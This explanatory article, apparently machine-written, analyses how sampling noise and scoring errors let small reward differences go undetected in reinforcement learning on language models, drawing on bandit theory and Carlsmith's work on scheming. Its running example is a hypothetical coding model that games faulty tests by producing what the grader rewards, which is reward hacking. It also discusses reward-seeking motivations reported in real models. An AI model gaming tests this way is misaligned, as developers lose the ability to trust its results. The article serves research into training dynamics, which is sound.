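# Sources of noise that create slack in reinforcement learning from feedback

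## What slack in training means, and how reinforcement learning from feedback works

Reinforcement learning from feedback trains an AI model on scores instead of worked examples. The model produces a response, a person or a program scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers of language models use it after pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. The score, or reward, can come from a human rater, a reward model (a second network trained to imitate raters' judgements), or a verifier, which marks an answer correct or incorrect.

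Training of this kind tends to raise the average reward, but it affects some of the behaviors that determine reward more strongly than others. A model may finish training with a habit that slightly lowers its reward, because the effect was too small to influence the algorithm. Slack is the degree to which training allows a model to earn less reward than it could. Noise is one source of slack. The algorithm works from a limited number of scored responses, the responses vary by chance, and some of the scores are wrong, so larger random differences and scoring errors can hide a small disadvantage.

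Slack affects which motivations a model ends up with. A motivation here is a pattern inside a model that drives its choices across many situations, such as caring about the task or about the reward. Two motivations can produce nearly the same behaviour in training but quite different behaviour later, and a slight difference in reward may be the only thing in training that favours one over the other.

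### Carlsmith's account of slack

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether advanced AIs might perform well in training as a way of gaining power later, describes slack in terms of how hard training pushes a model towards the behaviour that earns the most reward. A low-slack process pushes relentlessly, while a high-slack process leaves room for behaviour that earns less. Carlsmith adds that slack affects how well we can predict which model training will produce. When slack is low, the fact that a certain sort of model would earn less reward than its capabilities allow is a strong reason to think training will not produce it. That reason weakens as slack increases, so more kinds of model remain plausible and predictions become less certain.

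The phrase about capabilities excludes failures caused by a lack of ability. A model's failure to prove a theorem is evidence of slack only if the model could have found the proof but spent its effort on something else.

Carlsmith illustrates slack by comparing two firms. A strict financial firm immediately fires anyone who falls behind in generating profits. The employees who remain will probably care about little besides profit or, he adds, the profit their supervisors think they generate. At a lax firm, people drink martinis at lunch, work on projects only vaguely related to the business, and need to bring in some profit only some of the time. An observer could therefore infer a good deal about what drives someone who has lasted ten years at the strict firm, but very little about someone who has lasted as long at the lax one.

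His aside about supervisors suggests a distinction between random and systematic error. Suppose the strict firm's accounts contain random errors, unrelated to what any employee did. Firing then depends partly on chance, and the firm is laxer in effect than its managers intend. If the accounts instead consistently overstate the profit on one type of deal, the firm is as strict as ever, but it fills up with people who make that type of deal. Errors in a reward have the same effects. Random error, which is independent of the response given the response's true quality, weakens selection. Systematic error depends on some property of the response, so a model can learn to trigger it, and selection then favors the responses that the reward overrates.

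Slack also affects whether a model can keep a goal that only roughly matches what training rewards. In Carlsmith's example, a model learns to help people with science and acquires a general curiosity drive, which would sometimes lead it away from the most helpful action. A low-slack process would probably remove the drive for that reason, while a high-slack process might leave it in place.

He writes that he has no good way of making the concept of slack much more precise, and that thinking in these terms may ultimately mislead. He guesses that slack varies with the stage of training, and that pre-training "naively" seems to have less slack than fine-tuning by reinforcement learning. Pre-training can have slack because he uses "reward" loosely, for whatever signal a training process turns into updates. He also thinks developers may be able to control slack, for instance by training longer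 and on more data.

### Two motivations and a reward gap

Slack becomes less vague when we compare two particular motivations instead of asking how much slack there is in general. Take two versions of a coding assistant. Model A writes working code because it values the task, while Model B works out what the grader will reward and produces that. On nearly every prompt, both write working code, because the grader runs a set of tests that working code passes. On a few prompts, though, one of the tests is wrong and requires an output that contradicts the instructions. Model A follows the instructions and fails, while Model B at least sometimes infers what the test expects and passes.

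In the notation of reinforcement learning a model is a policy $\pi$, a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. Its expected reward over the training prompts $D$ is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

and the reward gap between the two motivations is

$$\Delta = J(\pi_B) - J(\pi_A) = f \cdot d,$$

where $f$ is the share of prompts on which the two models' expected scores differ and $d$ is the average difference on those prompts. To put invented numbers to it: if 2 prompts in 100 contain a wrong test, and Model B gains a full point on half of them while Model A gains nothing, then $\Delta = 0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.01$ on a scale from 0 to 1. Slack from noise then becomes a narrower question than Carlsmith's, namely how large $\Delta$ has to be before training reliably favours B.

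Model B is a caricature, but it has some basis in real models. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports signs of variants of reward-seeking in some current models. *Physics of RL toy scaling laws for the emergence of reward* points to cases where reasoning about reward emerged naturally in practice.

The picture of two finished models competing for selection is misleading in one respect. A training run has a single model, in which both motivations may be present, and it shifts weight between them. Carlsmith regards mixed models as a fairly plausible outcome. He adds that under strong pressure every motivation in the mixture would have to point at something closely correlated with reward, since training would weaken any that did not. The toy model in *Physics of RL toy scaling laws* makes the shift of weight explicit. It sorts every response into reward-seeking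 or not. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy produces a reward-seeking response, $s_B$ the average reward of such responses and $s_A$ the average reward of the rest. Then

$$J = p\,s_B + (1-p)\,s_A, \qquad \frac{dJ}{dp} = s_B - s_A = \Delta.$$

The toy model controls $p$ through one underlying parameter $z$, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the two average rewards stay fixed, the slope along that parameter is

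$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = p(1-p)\,\Delta.$$

So the push towards reward-seeking is proportional to the reward gap and also depends on how often reward-seeking occurs. With $\Delta = 0.01$, the slope is 0.0025 when half of the responses are reward-seeking and about 0.0001 when one in a hundred is. (In the full toy model, both skills also improve during training, possibly at different speeds, which complicates matters.) These slopes are exact, but real training runs rely on estimates from samples, which introduces noise.

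### Three explanations for a motivation that survives

If Model A still has its motivation at the end of a long training run, noise may have hidden the motivation's lower reward. Two other explanations are easy to confuse with noise because they produce the same observable result.

One is a tie between goals that earn the same reward. Carlsmith imagines a model that is rewarded for collecting gold coins, in environments where coins are the only gold objects. A model that pursues gold things in general does exactly as well as one that pursues gold coins, however intense the pressure. He explicitly separates this from slack, which would also leave room for models that collect fewer coins, such as one that sometimes goes after red things or one that thinks for a long time before it moves. In the notation above, $\Delta$ is zero on the training inputs, so measuring it with less noise doesn't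 break the tie. Changing the inputs does. If a gold cupcake is easier to reach than a gold coin and only coins are rewarded, the model with the broader goal starts to lose reward.

Ties may well be common. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* observes that quite different motivations lead to the same behaviour in training if each is optimal for being selected. Redwood Research gives an exact example. One AI cares about its reward on the whole episode (one complete attempt at a task), while another cares, at each step, only about the return on its current action, meaning the sum of the rewards that come afterwards. Language-model training usually gives a single reward at the end. If later rewards are not discounted, the return at every step then equals the reward for the episode, so the two AIs behave identically and no amount of that training can separate them.

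The remaining explanation is a penalty on change. Many training set-ups maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from it: it is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how much likelier the policy makes a response than the reference model does. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price. If the starting model behaves like Model A, a move towards Model B gains some reward and incurs some penalty, and the best available compromise can leave much of A in place. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, developers add the penalty to stop a model from over-optimising a reward that is only a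 proxy for what they want. He also reports that it has become less common with the shift to verifiable rewards, and that many reasoning-model set-ups turn it off entirely. For those runs this explanation drops out.

A thought experiment distinguishes the three cases. Suppose the trainers had unlimited samples and scores with no random error, but kept the wrong tests. If noise was protecting Model A, training would now replace it with Model B. This is the only one of the three cases that is slack from noise. The model that likes gold things in general would be unaffected. Under a KL penalty, training would settle on the same compromise as before, only more exactly. That compromise falls short of maximum reward, so it would count as slack under Carlsmith's broad definition, but the developers chose that slack and wrote it into the objective.

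### The training loop

Reinforcement learning on a language model repeats one cycle many times. The trainer draws a batch of prompts from a dataset, and the current model writes one or more responses to each. It writes token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), choosing each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so two responses to the same prompt can differ a lot. Each response receives a score. The algorithm converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each response scored than a baseline for that prompt, and uses them to adjust the model's parameters. The updated model then writes the next batch of responses.

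The score usually applies to the whole response. Lambert notes that in the standard set-up the response does not determine the next prompt, so an episode consists of one prompt, one response and one score. Longer tasks, in which the model takes several turns, are an exception. The source of the score depends on the task. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, raters first compared responses to about 33,000 prompts. These comparisons were used to train a reward model, which then scored the policy's responses during reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. A verifier for mathematics is simpler. In the version described in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a response receives 1 if its answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

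The rule that turns scores into updates goes back to REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. The difficulty it solves is that nobody can differentiate a rater or a test suite. For a single prompt the expected reward is a sum over all possible responses,

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y),$$

with $\theta$ for the model's parameters. The reward of a given response does not depend on $\theta$; only its probability does. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient is again an average over the policy's own responses:

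$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

This is the policy gradient, the direction of parameter change that most raises expected reward, and one can estimate it by sampling. One can also subtract from the reward any baseline $b(x)$ that does not depend on the response. Probabilities always sum to one, so $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero and the baseline leaves the expected gradient as it was, while a good baseline makes the individual estimates less erratic. With $N$ sampled responses the estimate is

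$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad A_i = r(x_i,y_i) - b(x_i).$$

A step along $\hat g$ makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the same $A_i$ multiplies every token's term. If a response of a thousand tokens passes the tests, the update reinforces all thousand, including a remark near the start about wanting to help the user, or about what the grader will check. It also reinforces any motivation at work in the response, whether or not that motivation contributed to the success.

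Algorithms differ mainly in how they compute the advantage. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard method in early work on language models, trains a separate value network to predict the reward to come at each token and uses the prediction as its baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which dispenses with that network. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

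$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

GRPO keeps PPO's clipping rule. A token stops contributing to the update once its probability has moved far enough in the favoured direction. The *DeepSeekMath* run used about 144,000 questions, 64 responses per question, a limit of 1,024 tokens, a KL coefficient of 0.04 and one update after each round of sampling.

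In the running example, if a prompt has a wrong test and only one of eight responses passes, written in the manner of Model B, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The formula then gives the passing response an advantage of about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4, so the update strongly favours B. On an ordinary prompt, where either motivation succeeds half the time, four of the eight responses might pass. Each pass gets +1 and each failure gets −1, so the update favours whichever motivation happens to be more common among the passing responses. These chance effects average out over many prompts, but they may not within a single batch. If 2 prompts in 100 have wrong tests, there are 49 ordinary prompts for each one that distinguishes the two motivations.

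### The contrast with supervised training

Supervised training, which includes pre-training, gives the model a text and penalises it for assigning a low probability to each next token:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta\big(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_{<t}\big).$$

Here $y^*$ is the text the model should reproduce. *DeepSeekMath* writes supervised fine-tuning and GRPO as versions of one formula, in which a coefficient multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability. In supervised fine-tuning, the text comes from a fixed dataset and the coefficient is always 1. In GRPO, the model writes the text itself and the coefficient depends on the reward. Supervised fine-tuning therefore provides a target at every token, and the main source of randomness is which texts are in the batch. Reinforcement learning provides one reward for a whole response, and sampling that response adds more randomness.

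This lends some support to Carlsmith's guess that pre-training leaves less slack, for which he offers no detailed argument. A slight error in predicting a common word raises the model's loss every time the word occurs, and over a large corpus these small increases add up to a clear signal. But Carlsmith made the guess in November 2023, and reinforcement learning has grown since. Lambert describes the reinforcement-learning stage of Tülu 3, an openly documented model, as a small run on roughly 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1, a later reasoning model, went through large-scale reinforcement learning "until convergence", and by Lambert's account the compute for such stages has continued to rise rapidly. If longer training on more data does reduce slack, as Carlsmith suggests it might, the difference between pre-training and reinforcement learning may have narrowed. More compute does not guarantee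 this, since a run can use much of its compute on prompts where the two motivations get the same reward.

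## When a reward difference is too small for training to detect

Whether training can detect a reward gap depends on the size of the gap, the spread of the rewards, how often each motivation is active, and the number of responses. Adding noise to the toy model with a single parameter $z$ is enough to relate these quantities.

### Signal and noise in one parameter

As before, $z$ sets the probability $p$ that the policy acts on motivation B instead of A, and B earns $\Delta$ more reward on average. Suppose training adjusts only $z$, and the reward has standard deviation $\sigma$ under either motivation. This $\sigma$ includes everything else that makes rewards vary, such as random token sampling and random scoring errors. A systematic error that favours B is part of $\Delta$ instead, because it raises B's average reward.

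The derivative of a response's log-probability with respect to $z$ is $1-p$ if the response came from B and $-p$ if it came from A. REINFORCE multiplies this derivative by the reward minus a baseline $b$. The expected contribution $g$ of one response is the slope derived earlier,

$$\mathbb{E}[g] = p(1-p)\Delta.$$

For the noise, assume that $b$ is close to the average reward and that $\Delta$ is small compared with $\sigma$. The square of $g$ then averages $(1-p)^2\sigma^2$ for B's responses and $p^2\sigma^2$ for A's, so

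$$\mathrm{Var}(g) \approx p(1-p)^2\sigma^2 + (1-p)p^2\sigma^2 = p(1-p)\,\sigma^2,$$

and the standard deviation is about $\sigma\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Averaging over $N$ independent responses leaves the signal unchanged and divides the noise by $\sqrt{N}$. The two are equal when

$$N = \frac{\sigma^2}{p(1-p)\,\Delta^2}.$$

This is the detection threshold. It is only a convention, because at this $N$ the averaged update still points the wrong way by chance about 16% of the time. With four times as many responses, that falls to about 2%.

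### A worked run

A pass-or-fail reward has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.5$ when half of the responses pass. With the gap of 0.01 from the example with wrong tests, $N$ is 10,000 if the two motivations are equally common, and about 2.5 million if B produces one response in a thousand. $N$ is larger in the second case because only about 2,500 of the 2.5 million responses come from B, and the average of 2,500 such rewards has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{2500} = 0.01$, equal to the gap.

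A hypothetical run of 1,000 updates with 8,192 responses each uses a total of $M$ ≈ 8.2 million responses. If $p$ stays roughly constant, the smallest gap the whole run can detect is $\sigma/\sqrt{p(1-p)M}$. The figures below are illustrative, not measurements from a real run.

| Share of responses from B | Responses needed for a gap of 0.01 | Smallest gap the run resolves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.00035 |
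| 0.1 | 28,000 | 0.0006 |
| 0.01 | 250,000 | 0.0018 |
| 0.001 | 2.5 million | 0.0055 |

Doubling the length of a training run lowers the smallest detectable reward difference by only 29%, and lowering it tenfold takes a hundred times as many responses.

Training applies each update immediately, including the misleading ones, rather than pooling all this evidence first. With a reward gap of 0.01 and equally common motivations, a single batch of 8,192 responses moves $z$ towards B about 82% of the time. If B drives only one response in a thousand, this falls to 52%. A small gap therefore only slightly biases a long series of mostly random steps.

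Even a reward gap that the run can detect may change the model very little. Let $\eta$ be the learning rate, here the size of the step that training takes in $z$ per response. Without noise, moving $p$ from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about $1{,}013/(\eta\Delta)$ responses, and moving it from 0.5 to 0.99 takes about $108/(\eta\Delta)$. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\Delta = 0.01$, the move from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 10 million responses. The run of 8.2 million would raise the share of responses in which B is active from 0.1% to about 0.5%.

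### When the assumptions fail

The formula for $N$ assumes B's advantage has the same sign on every prompt. In the coding example, Model B gains half a point on the 2 prompts in 100 that have a wrong test. Suppose a reviewer reads the code on 1 other prompt in 100 and deducts half a point from answers written to suit the tests. The net gap falls from 0.01 to 0.005, and at $p = 0.5$ the threshold rises from 10,000 responses to 40,000. If reviewers covered 1.8 prompts in 100, the gap would be 0.001 and the threshold would be 1 million responses. At 2 in 100 the two motivations earn equal reward, and above that rate training favours A.

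This calculation also assumes that a single parameter governs the choice on every prompt. Suppose instead that there are ten kinds of task, each with its own parameter and its own gap of 0.01. Each parameter then learns from only a tenth of the responses, so the run needs 100,000 responses to do what 10,000 did before. This example doesn't show how far real models share motivations across tasks.

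Separate parameters can also make detection much faster if the gap is concentrated on a few prompts. Suppose B gains $d$ on a share $f$ of prompts and nothing elsewhere. Training needs $\sigma^2/(p(1-p)f^2d^2)$ responses to detect the gap through a parameter that acts on all prompts, but only a fraction $f$ of that number, $\sigma^2/(p(1-p)fd^2)$, through a parameter that acts only on the affected prompts. In the coding example, the requirement drops from 10,000 responses to about 200, of which only 4 involve a wrong test. The approximation is crude for a gap this large, but the difference in scale is real. So if a model can recognise a wrong test, training may teach it the narrow habit of satisfying wrong tests long before a general concern for reward gains a detectable advantage.

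Once a model has the narrow habit, it passes those tests whichever motivation it has, so the gap between the motivations shrinks. This violates another assumption, that the gap stays constant. If a gap of 0.01 lasts for the first tenth of the run and then vanishes, the rest of the run adds noise but no signal, and the average gap is 0.001. That still exceeds the threshold of 0.00035 for equally common motivations, but it is far below the threshold of 0.0055 for when B is rare, which a constant gap of 0.01 would have exceeded. Changes during training can also help B. If its share rises from 0.001 to 0.01, each further comparison needs about a tenth as many samples, and if the pass rate rises from 50% to 95%, $\sigma$ falls to about 0.22 and $N$ to about a fifth, provided the gap persists.

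The last assumption is that nothing else moves $z$. In a real network the same weights serve many purposes, so learning about other matters will probably disturb $z$ as well. If these disturbances are random, with standard deviation $\tau$ per response, the threshold becomes

$$N = \frac{\sigma^2 p(1-p) + \tau^2}{p^2(1-p)^2\Delta^2}.$$

With $\tau = 0.05$, this hardly matters at $p = 0.5$, where $N$ rises from 10,000 to 10,400. At $p = 0.001$, $N$ rises from 2.5 million to almost 28 million, more than three times the length of the run. The increase is much larger when B is rare because the signal from B is weaker but the disturbances are not.

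Disturbances that always push in the same direction are worse, because more responses only make their effect more certain. Suppose that improvement at arithmetic happens to lower $z$ by 0.0001 per response. The signal for B is 0.0025 per response at $p = 0.5$, which easily outweighs the disturbance, but at $p = 0.001$ the signal is 0.00001, a tenth of the disturbance. A KL penalty also pushes consistently. In this model it changes the expected update to $p(1-p)\big[\Delta - \beta(z - z_0)\big]$, where $z_0$ is the reference model's value, so $z$ stops moving once it has shifted by $\Delta/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.04$ and a gap of 0.01, B's share rises from 0.5 to 0.56 and stays there.

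### What any learner must pay for a small gap

A better algorithm can reduce the number of samples needed only up to a limit. Statisticians have studied this limit with multi-armed bandits, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options, or arms, whose average rewards it does not know. The learner's regret is the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best option. In *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, Lai and Robbins (1985) proved that a learner without prior knowledge of the rewards cannot avoid regret of order $\log n$ over $n$ choices. For two options whose average rewards differ by a small gap $\Delta$, the regret is of order $\log(n)/\Delta$. Each wrong choice lowers the expected reward by $\Delta$, so the learner makes on the order of $\log(n)/\Delta^2$ wrong choices.

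A learner that knows enough in advance can avoid the logarithm, but its regret still grows as the gap shrinks. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013) considered a learner that knows $\Delta$ and the best average reward, but not which of two options has it. They found a rule whose regret never exceeds $\Delta + 16/\Delta$, and proved that no rule can guarantee less than $1/\Delta$. With a gap of 0.01, a regret of $1/\Delta$ is 100, which corresponds to 10,000 wrong choices.

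The same inverse square appears when the learner only has to name the best option and the rewards earned along the way do not count. *Open Problem* (2016) reviews the known bounds for this task, called best-arm identification. Mannor and Tsitsiklis showed in 2004 that, with two options, limiting the chance of a wrong answer to $\delta$ takes on the order of $\Delta^{-2}\ln(1/\delta)$ samples. Farrell had shown in 1964 that the number of samples also includes a term of order $\Delta^{-2}\ln\ln(1/\Delta)$, but the factor $\ln\ln(1/\Delta)$ is only about 1.5 for a gap of 0.01. Those bounds apply to a learner that may keep sampling until it is confident. A training run is more like the version with a fixed budget of samples. *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) gives separate lower bounds for the two versions, and these bounds differ in general.

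When the two motivations are equally common, REINFORCE is about as efficient as directly comparing their average rewards. Its threshold at $p = 0.5$ is $4\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ responses. If that many responses are split equally between the motivations, the difference between the two sample averages has a standard error equal to the gap $\Delta$. REINFORCE is less efficient when one motivation is rare, because it samples from its own policy and so seldom draws a response with that motivation to compare.

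### How a high learning rate can commit to the worse option

The threshold $N$ does not contain the learning rate, because a larger step magnifies signal and noise alike. That holds only while $p$ stays about the same. Random steps shift $z$ by about one unit after $1/(\eta^2\sigma^2p(1-p))$ responses, and one unit is enough to take $p$ from 0.5 down to 0.27. If that happens before the gap has had $N$ responses in which to show, chance may settle the matter. Comparing the two numbers gives the condition for trouble:

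$$\eta \gtrsim \frac{\Delta}{\sigma^2}.$$

Work on gradient bandits confirms this rough argument. A gradient bandit algorithm keeps one parameter per option, converts the parameters into probabilities, and updates the parameters by REINFORCE after each choice. With two options, the expected update to the better option's parameter is $\eta\,p(1-p)\Delta$, as in the two-motivation model.

Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, studied two options with rewards between −1 and 1 whose averages differ by $\Delta$. They showed that regret grows only logarithmically with the length of the run if the learning rate $\eta$ is slightly below $\Delta$, but that if $\eta$ is slightly above $\Delta$, there are problems on which regret over $T$ steps grows at least as fast as a power of $T$, roughly $T^{1-\Delta/\eta}$. Their proof uses one option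 that pays +1 or −1 with a slightly positive average and another that always pays 0. An early streak of −1s lowers the probability of choosing the better option. Once that probability is below $1/(2T)$, the algorithm will probably never choose that option again before the run ends, and so never correct the mistake.

They also simulated 10,000 runs of 20,000 steps each, with two options whose average rewards were 0.1 and 0. They counted a run as failed if it did worse than choosing at random throughout. The failure rate was 0.06% when the learning rate was half the gap between the average rewards, 0.5% when it equaled the gap, 3.6% at twice the gap and 15.5% at five times the gap. Runs failed even though each lasted about fifty times the detection threshold, which is about 400 steps here because the rewards had a standard deviation of about 1. At the highest learning rate, extra time helped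 little, since the failure rate was 19.9% after 5,000 steps and still 15.5% after 20,000. When they used ten options, eight of which always gave a reward of −1, the failure rate at the highest learning rate rose to about 30%.

A small difference between two good options is harder to detect when there are also many much worse options. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) analyzes this case using a continuous-time approximation of the algorithm. At first, training mostly moves probability from the bad options to the two good ones. A good option that happens to be ahead is sampled more often, so it takes more of this probability and extends its lead. Chance differences grow along with the real one, so training effectively settles on one of the two at random unless the learning rate is as small as about $\Delta^2$. For a gap of 0.01 that is 0.0001,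 a hundred times stricter than the condition for two options. The proof requires a number of bad options that grows with the logarithm of the run's length, and Lattimore believes that three options in total are too few to produce the effect.

His formula for the expected change also shows that a head start can outweigh the gap without any noise. Let the better option B have probability 0.01 and the slightly worse option A 0.03, and let the policy's average reward be 0.5 below B's. With a gap of 0.01, the expected change in B's parameter relative to A's is

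$$\eta\big[0.03 \times 0.01 + (0.01 - 0.03)\times 0.5\big] = -0.0097\,\eta.$$

The gap contributes only +0.0003 of this. Something similar may happen in a language model that is still learning to do its tasks. If both motivations produce far better answers than the model's other, incompetent responses, the more common motivation may gain more as the model improves. The analogy is loose, because a language model's responses share parameters, while a bandit's options have separate ones. For the same reason, a language model's published learning rate does not translate into $\eta$. Averaging each update over a large batch also reduces the noise, which permits larger steps.

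### Convergence in the limit and in a finite run

Several theorems appear to imply that none of this matters in the end. They are hard to prove because any policy that always makes the same choice has zero gradient, even if the choice is bad, so an algorithm might settle there. Older analyses also needed a learning rate that shrinks over time, because near such a policy the expected progress vanishes while their bound on the noise stays constant. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, showed that the noise shrinks too. The two-motivation model has the same property, because the mean and variance of an update both contain the factor $p(1-p)$. They concluded that with a small constant learning rate, the policy converges to the best option with probability 1. Baudry and colleagues later raised a problem with the accompanying claim of logarithmic regret.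 Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, thinks a corrected argument probably gives a slightly weaker bound.

*Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extended the convergence result to every constant learning rate, however large, provided that no two options have equal average rewards. The key step is showing that the algorithm never chooses one option forever. As an option's probability approaches 1, the updates that reinforce it shrink, so the combined probability of the others falls no faster than about $1/t$ after $t$ steps. The sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ grows without limit, so the algorithm chooses some other option infinitely often. More aggressive methods, such as natural policy gradient, lack this safeguard when they estimate gradients from samples, and can settle permanently on a worse option.

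In a run of 8.2 million steps, though, that sum reaches only about 16. Up to a constant factor, a policy that had nearly settled on the worse option might still try another one that many times. Detecting a gap of 0.01 takes thousands of responses, so 16 are too few. Baudry and colleagues also note that recovery from a very small probability can take exponentially long even with exact gradients, which have no noise. In the two-motivation model, with $\eta$ and $\Delta$ both 0.01, raising $p$ from one in a million to one half takes about 10 billion responses.

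Regret bounds apply to finite runs, but their constants can be enormous. Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved in continuous time that the policy converges for any constant learning rate, and that regret is logarithmic if the rate is below $2\Delta/(d\sigma^2)$, where $d$ is the number of options and all rewards have the same spread. For two options this threshold is $\Delta/\sigma^2$. Their bound also includes a term that is independent of run length but grows exponentially with $d$. With ten options, a smallest gap of 0.01, a largest gap of 1, $\sigma = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.001, the term is about $10^{24}$. A run of 8.2 million steps cannot lose more than 8.2 million in reward, so the bound is uninformative here, though actual regret may be far smaller. Because this term can be so large, the theorem is consistent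 with Lattimore's example, in which the algorithm may favour the wrong option for an entire run.

A very small learning rate prevents early commitment, but the run may then end before the policy has changed much. With ten options, the same gaps and 8.2 million steps, Lattimore's bound for ordinary discrete steps applies only to learning rates up to about $5 \times 10^{-8}$. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and its constants are loose, so larger rates may also work. At $5 \times 10^{-8}$, the two-motivation model would need over 200 billion responses to raise $p$ from 0.5 to 0.99, even without noise.

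Kulkarni and Lugosi (1997) proved that for every learning rule and every number of choices $n$, there is a pair of options on which the rule's regret is almost as large as that of random guessing. The convergence theorems assume a fixed reward gap between the options and a run that can grow until the gap has an effect. But developers choose a fixed length for the run, and at any length some gaps are too small to have a reliable effect.

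## Variance of policy-gradient estimates

The detection threshold came from a model with one adjustable parameter, but a language model has billions, and a training run estimates the gradient for all of them from the same batch of responses. Researchers have measured how noisy these estimates are. Whether a noisy gradient indicates high slack depends on how the noise adds up over a run and how much of it falls in the direction that separates two motivations.

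### Where the noise comes from

Policy-gradient estimates are noisy partly because tokens are sampled randomly, and partly because each batch contains only some of the prompts, and different prompts would update the parameters in different directions. When the model acts in an environment, such as a game against an unpredictable opponent, identical actions can also lead to different outcomes.

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, separate the variation between prompts from the variation within them. If a batch of $B$ responses contains $m$ responses to each of $B/m$ prompts, the covariance of the gradient estimate is

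$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat g) = \frac{1}{B}\Sigma_w + \frac{m}{B}\Sigma_b,$$

where $\Sigma_w$ describes variation among responses to the same prompt and $\Sigma_b$ describes variation between the prompts' average gradients. For a fixed number of responses, sampling eight per prompt instead of one multiplies the between-prompt term by eight. They confirmed the effect on a model with 7 billion parameters, and the difference was larger when the prompts came from several domains. In the coding example, where 2 prompts in 100 have a wrong test, a batch of 1,024 responses to different prompts contains about 20 wrong tests. With eight responses per prompt it contains two or three on average, and about one batch in thirteen contains none.

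Long responses add noise because a single score multiplies every token's term. Let $X_t$ be the gradient of the log-probability of token $t$. Given the tokens before it, $X_t$ averages to zero, so the terms for different tokens are uncorrelated and their squared lengths add up. If each has an average squared length of at most $C$, a response of $H$ tokens satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|\sum_{t=1}^{H} X_t\Big\|^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\|X_t\|^2 \le CH.$$

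Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, use this argument to show that the variance of the REINFORCE estimate is at most $CH$ when the final reward is between 0 and 1. This bound grows linearly with the task's length, or horizon, $H$. If rewards accumulate at every step, the total reward can also grow with $H$, and the bound becomes proportional to $H^3$.

### The gradient noise scale

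Variance matters only in relation to the signal. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, compare the two with a single number. Let $G$ be the true gradient and $\Sigma$ the covariance of gradients from single examples. The average over a batch of $B$ independent examples has mean $G$ and covariance $\Sigma/B$. Its expected squared error is therefore $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/B$, where the trace adds up the variances of all the components. Dividing by the squared length of $G$ gives

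$$\frac{\mathbb{E}|G_{\mathrm{est}}-G|^2}{|G|^2} = \frac{\mathcal{B}_{\mathrm{simple}}}{B}, \qquad \mathcal{B}_{\mathrm{simple}} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}.$$

The simple noise scale is the batch size at which the noise in an update is as large as the signal. In the model with a single parameter $z$, its formula reduces to the detection threshold $N$.

The link to batch size comes from asking how much one update can lower the loss $L$. For a step of size $\epsilon$ along the estimated gradient,

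$$\mathbb{E}[L(\theta-\epsilon G_{\mathrm{est}})] \approx L(\theta) - \epsilon|G|^2 + \tfrac12\epsilon^2\Big(G^{T}KG + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K\Sigma)}{B}\Big),$$

where the matrix $K$ holds the second derivatives of the loss, or its curvature. Noise enters only through the last term, which grows with the square of the step, so a noisier gradient calls for a smaller step. With the best step size, the improvement is

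$$\Delta L = \frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1+\mathcal{B}_{\mathrm{noise}}/B}, \qquad \mathcal{B}_{\mathrm{noise}} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K\Sigma)}{G^{T}KG}.$$

If the curvature is the same in every direction, $K$ cancels and $\mathcal{B}_{\mathrm{noise}}$ becomes the simple noise scale. McCandlish and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic, but found the two quantities typically differed only by a small constant factor.

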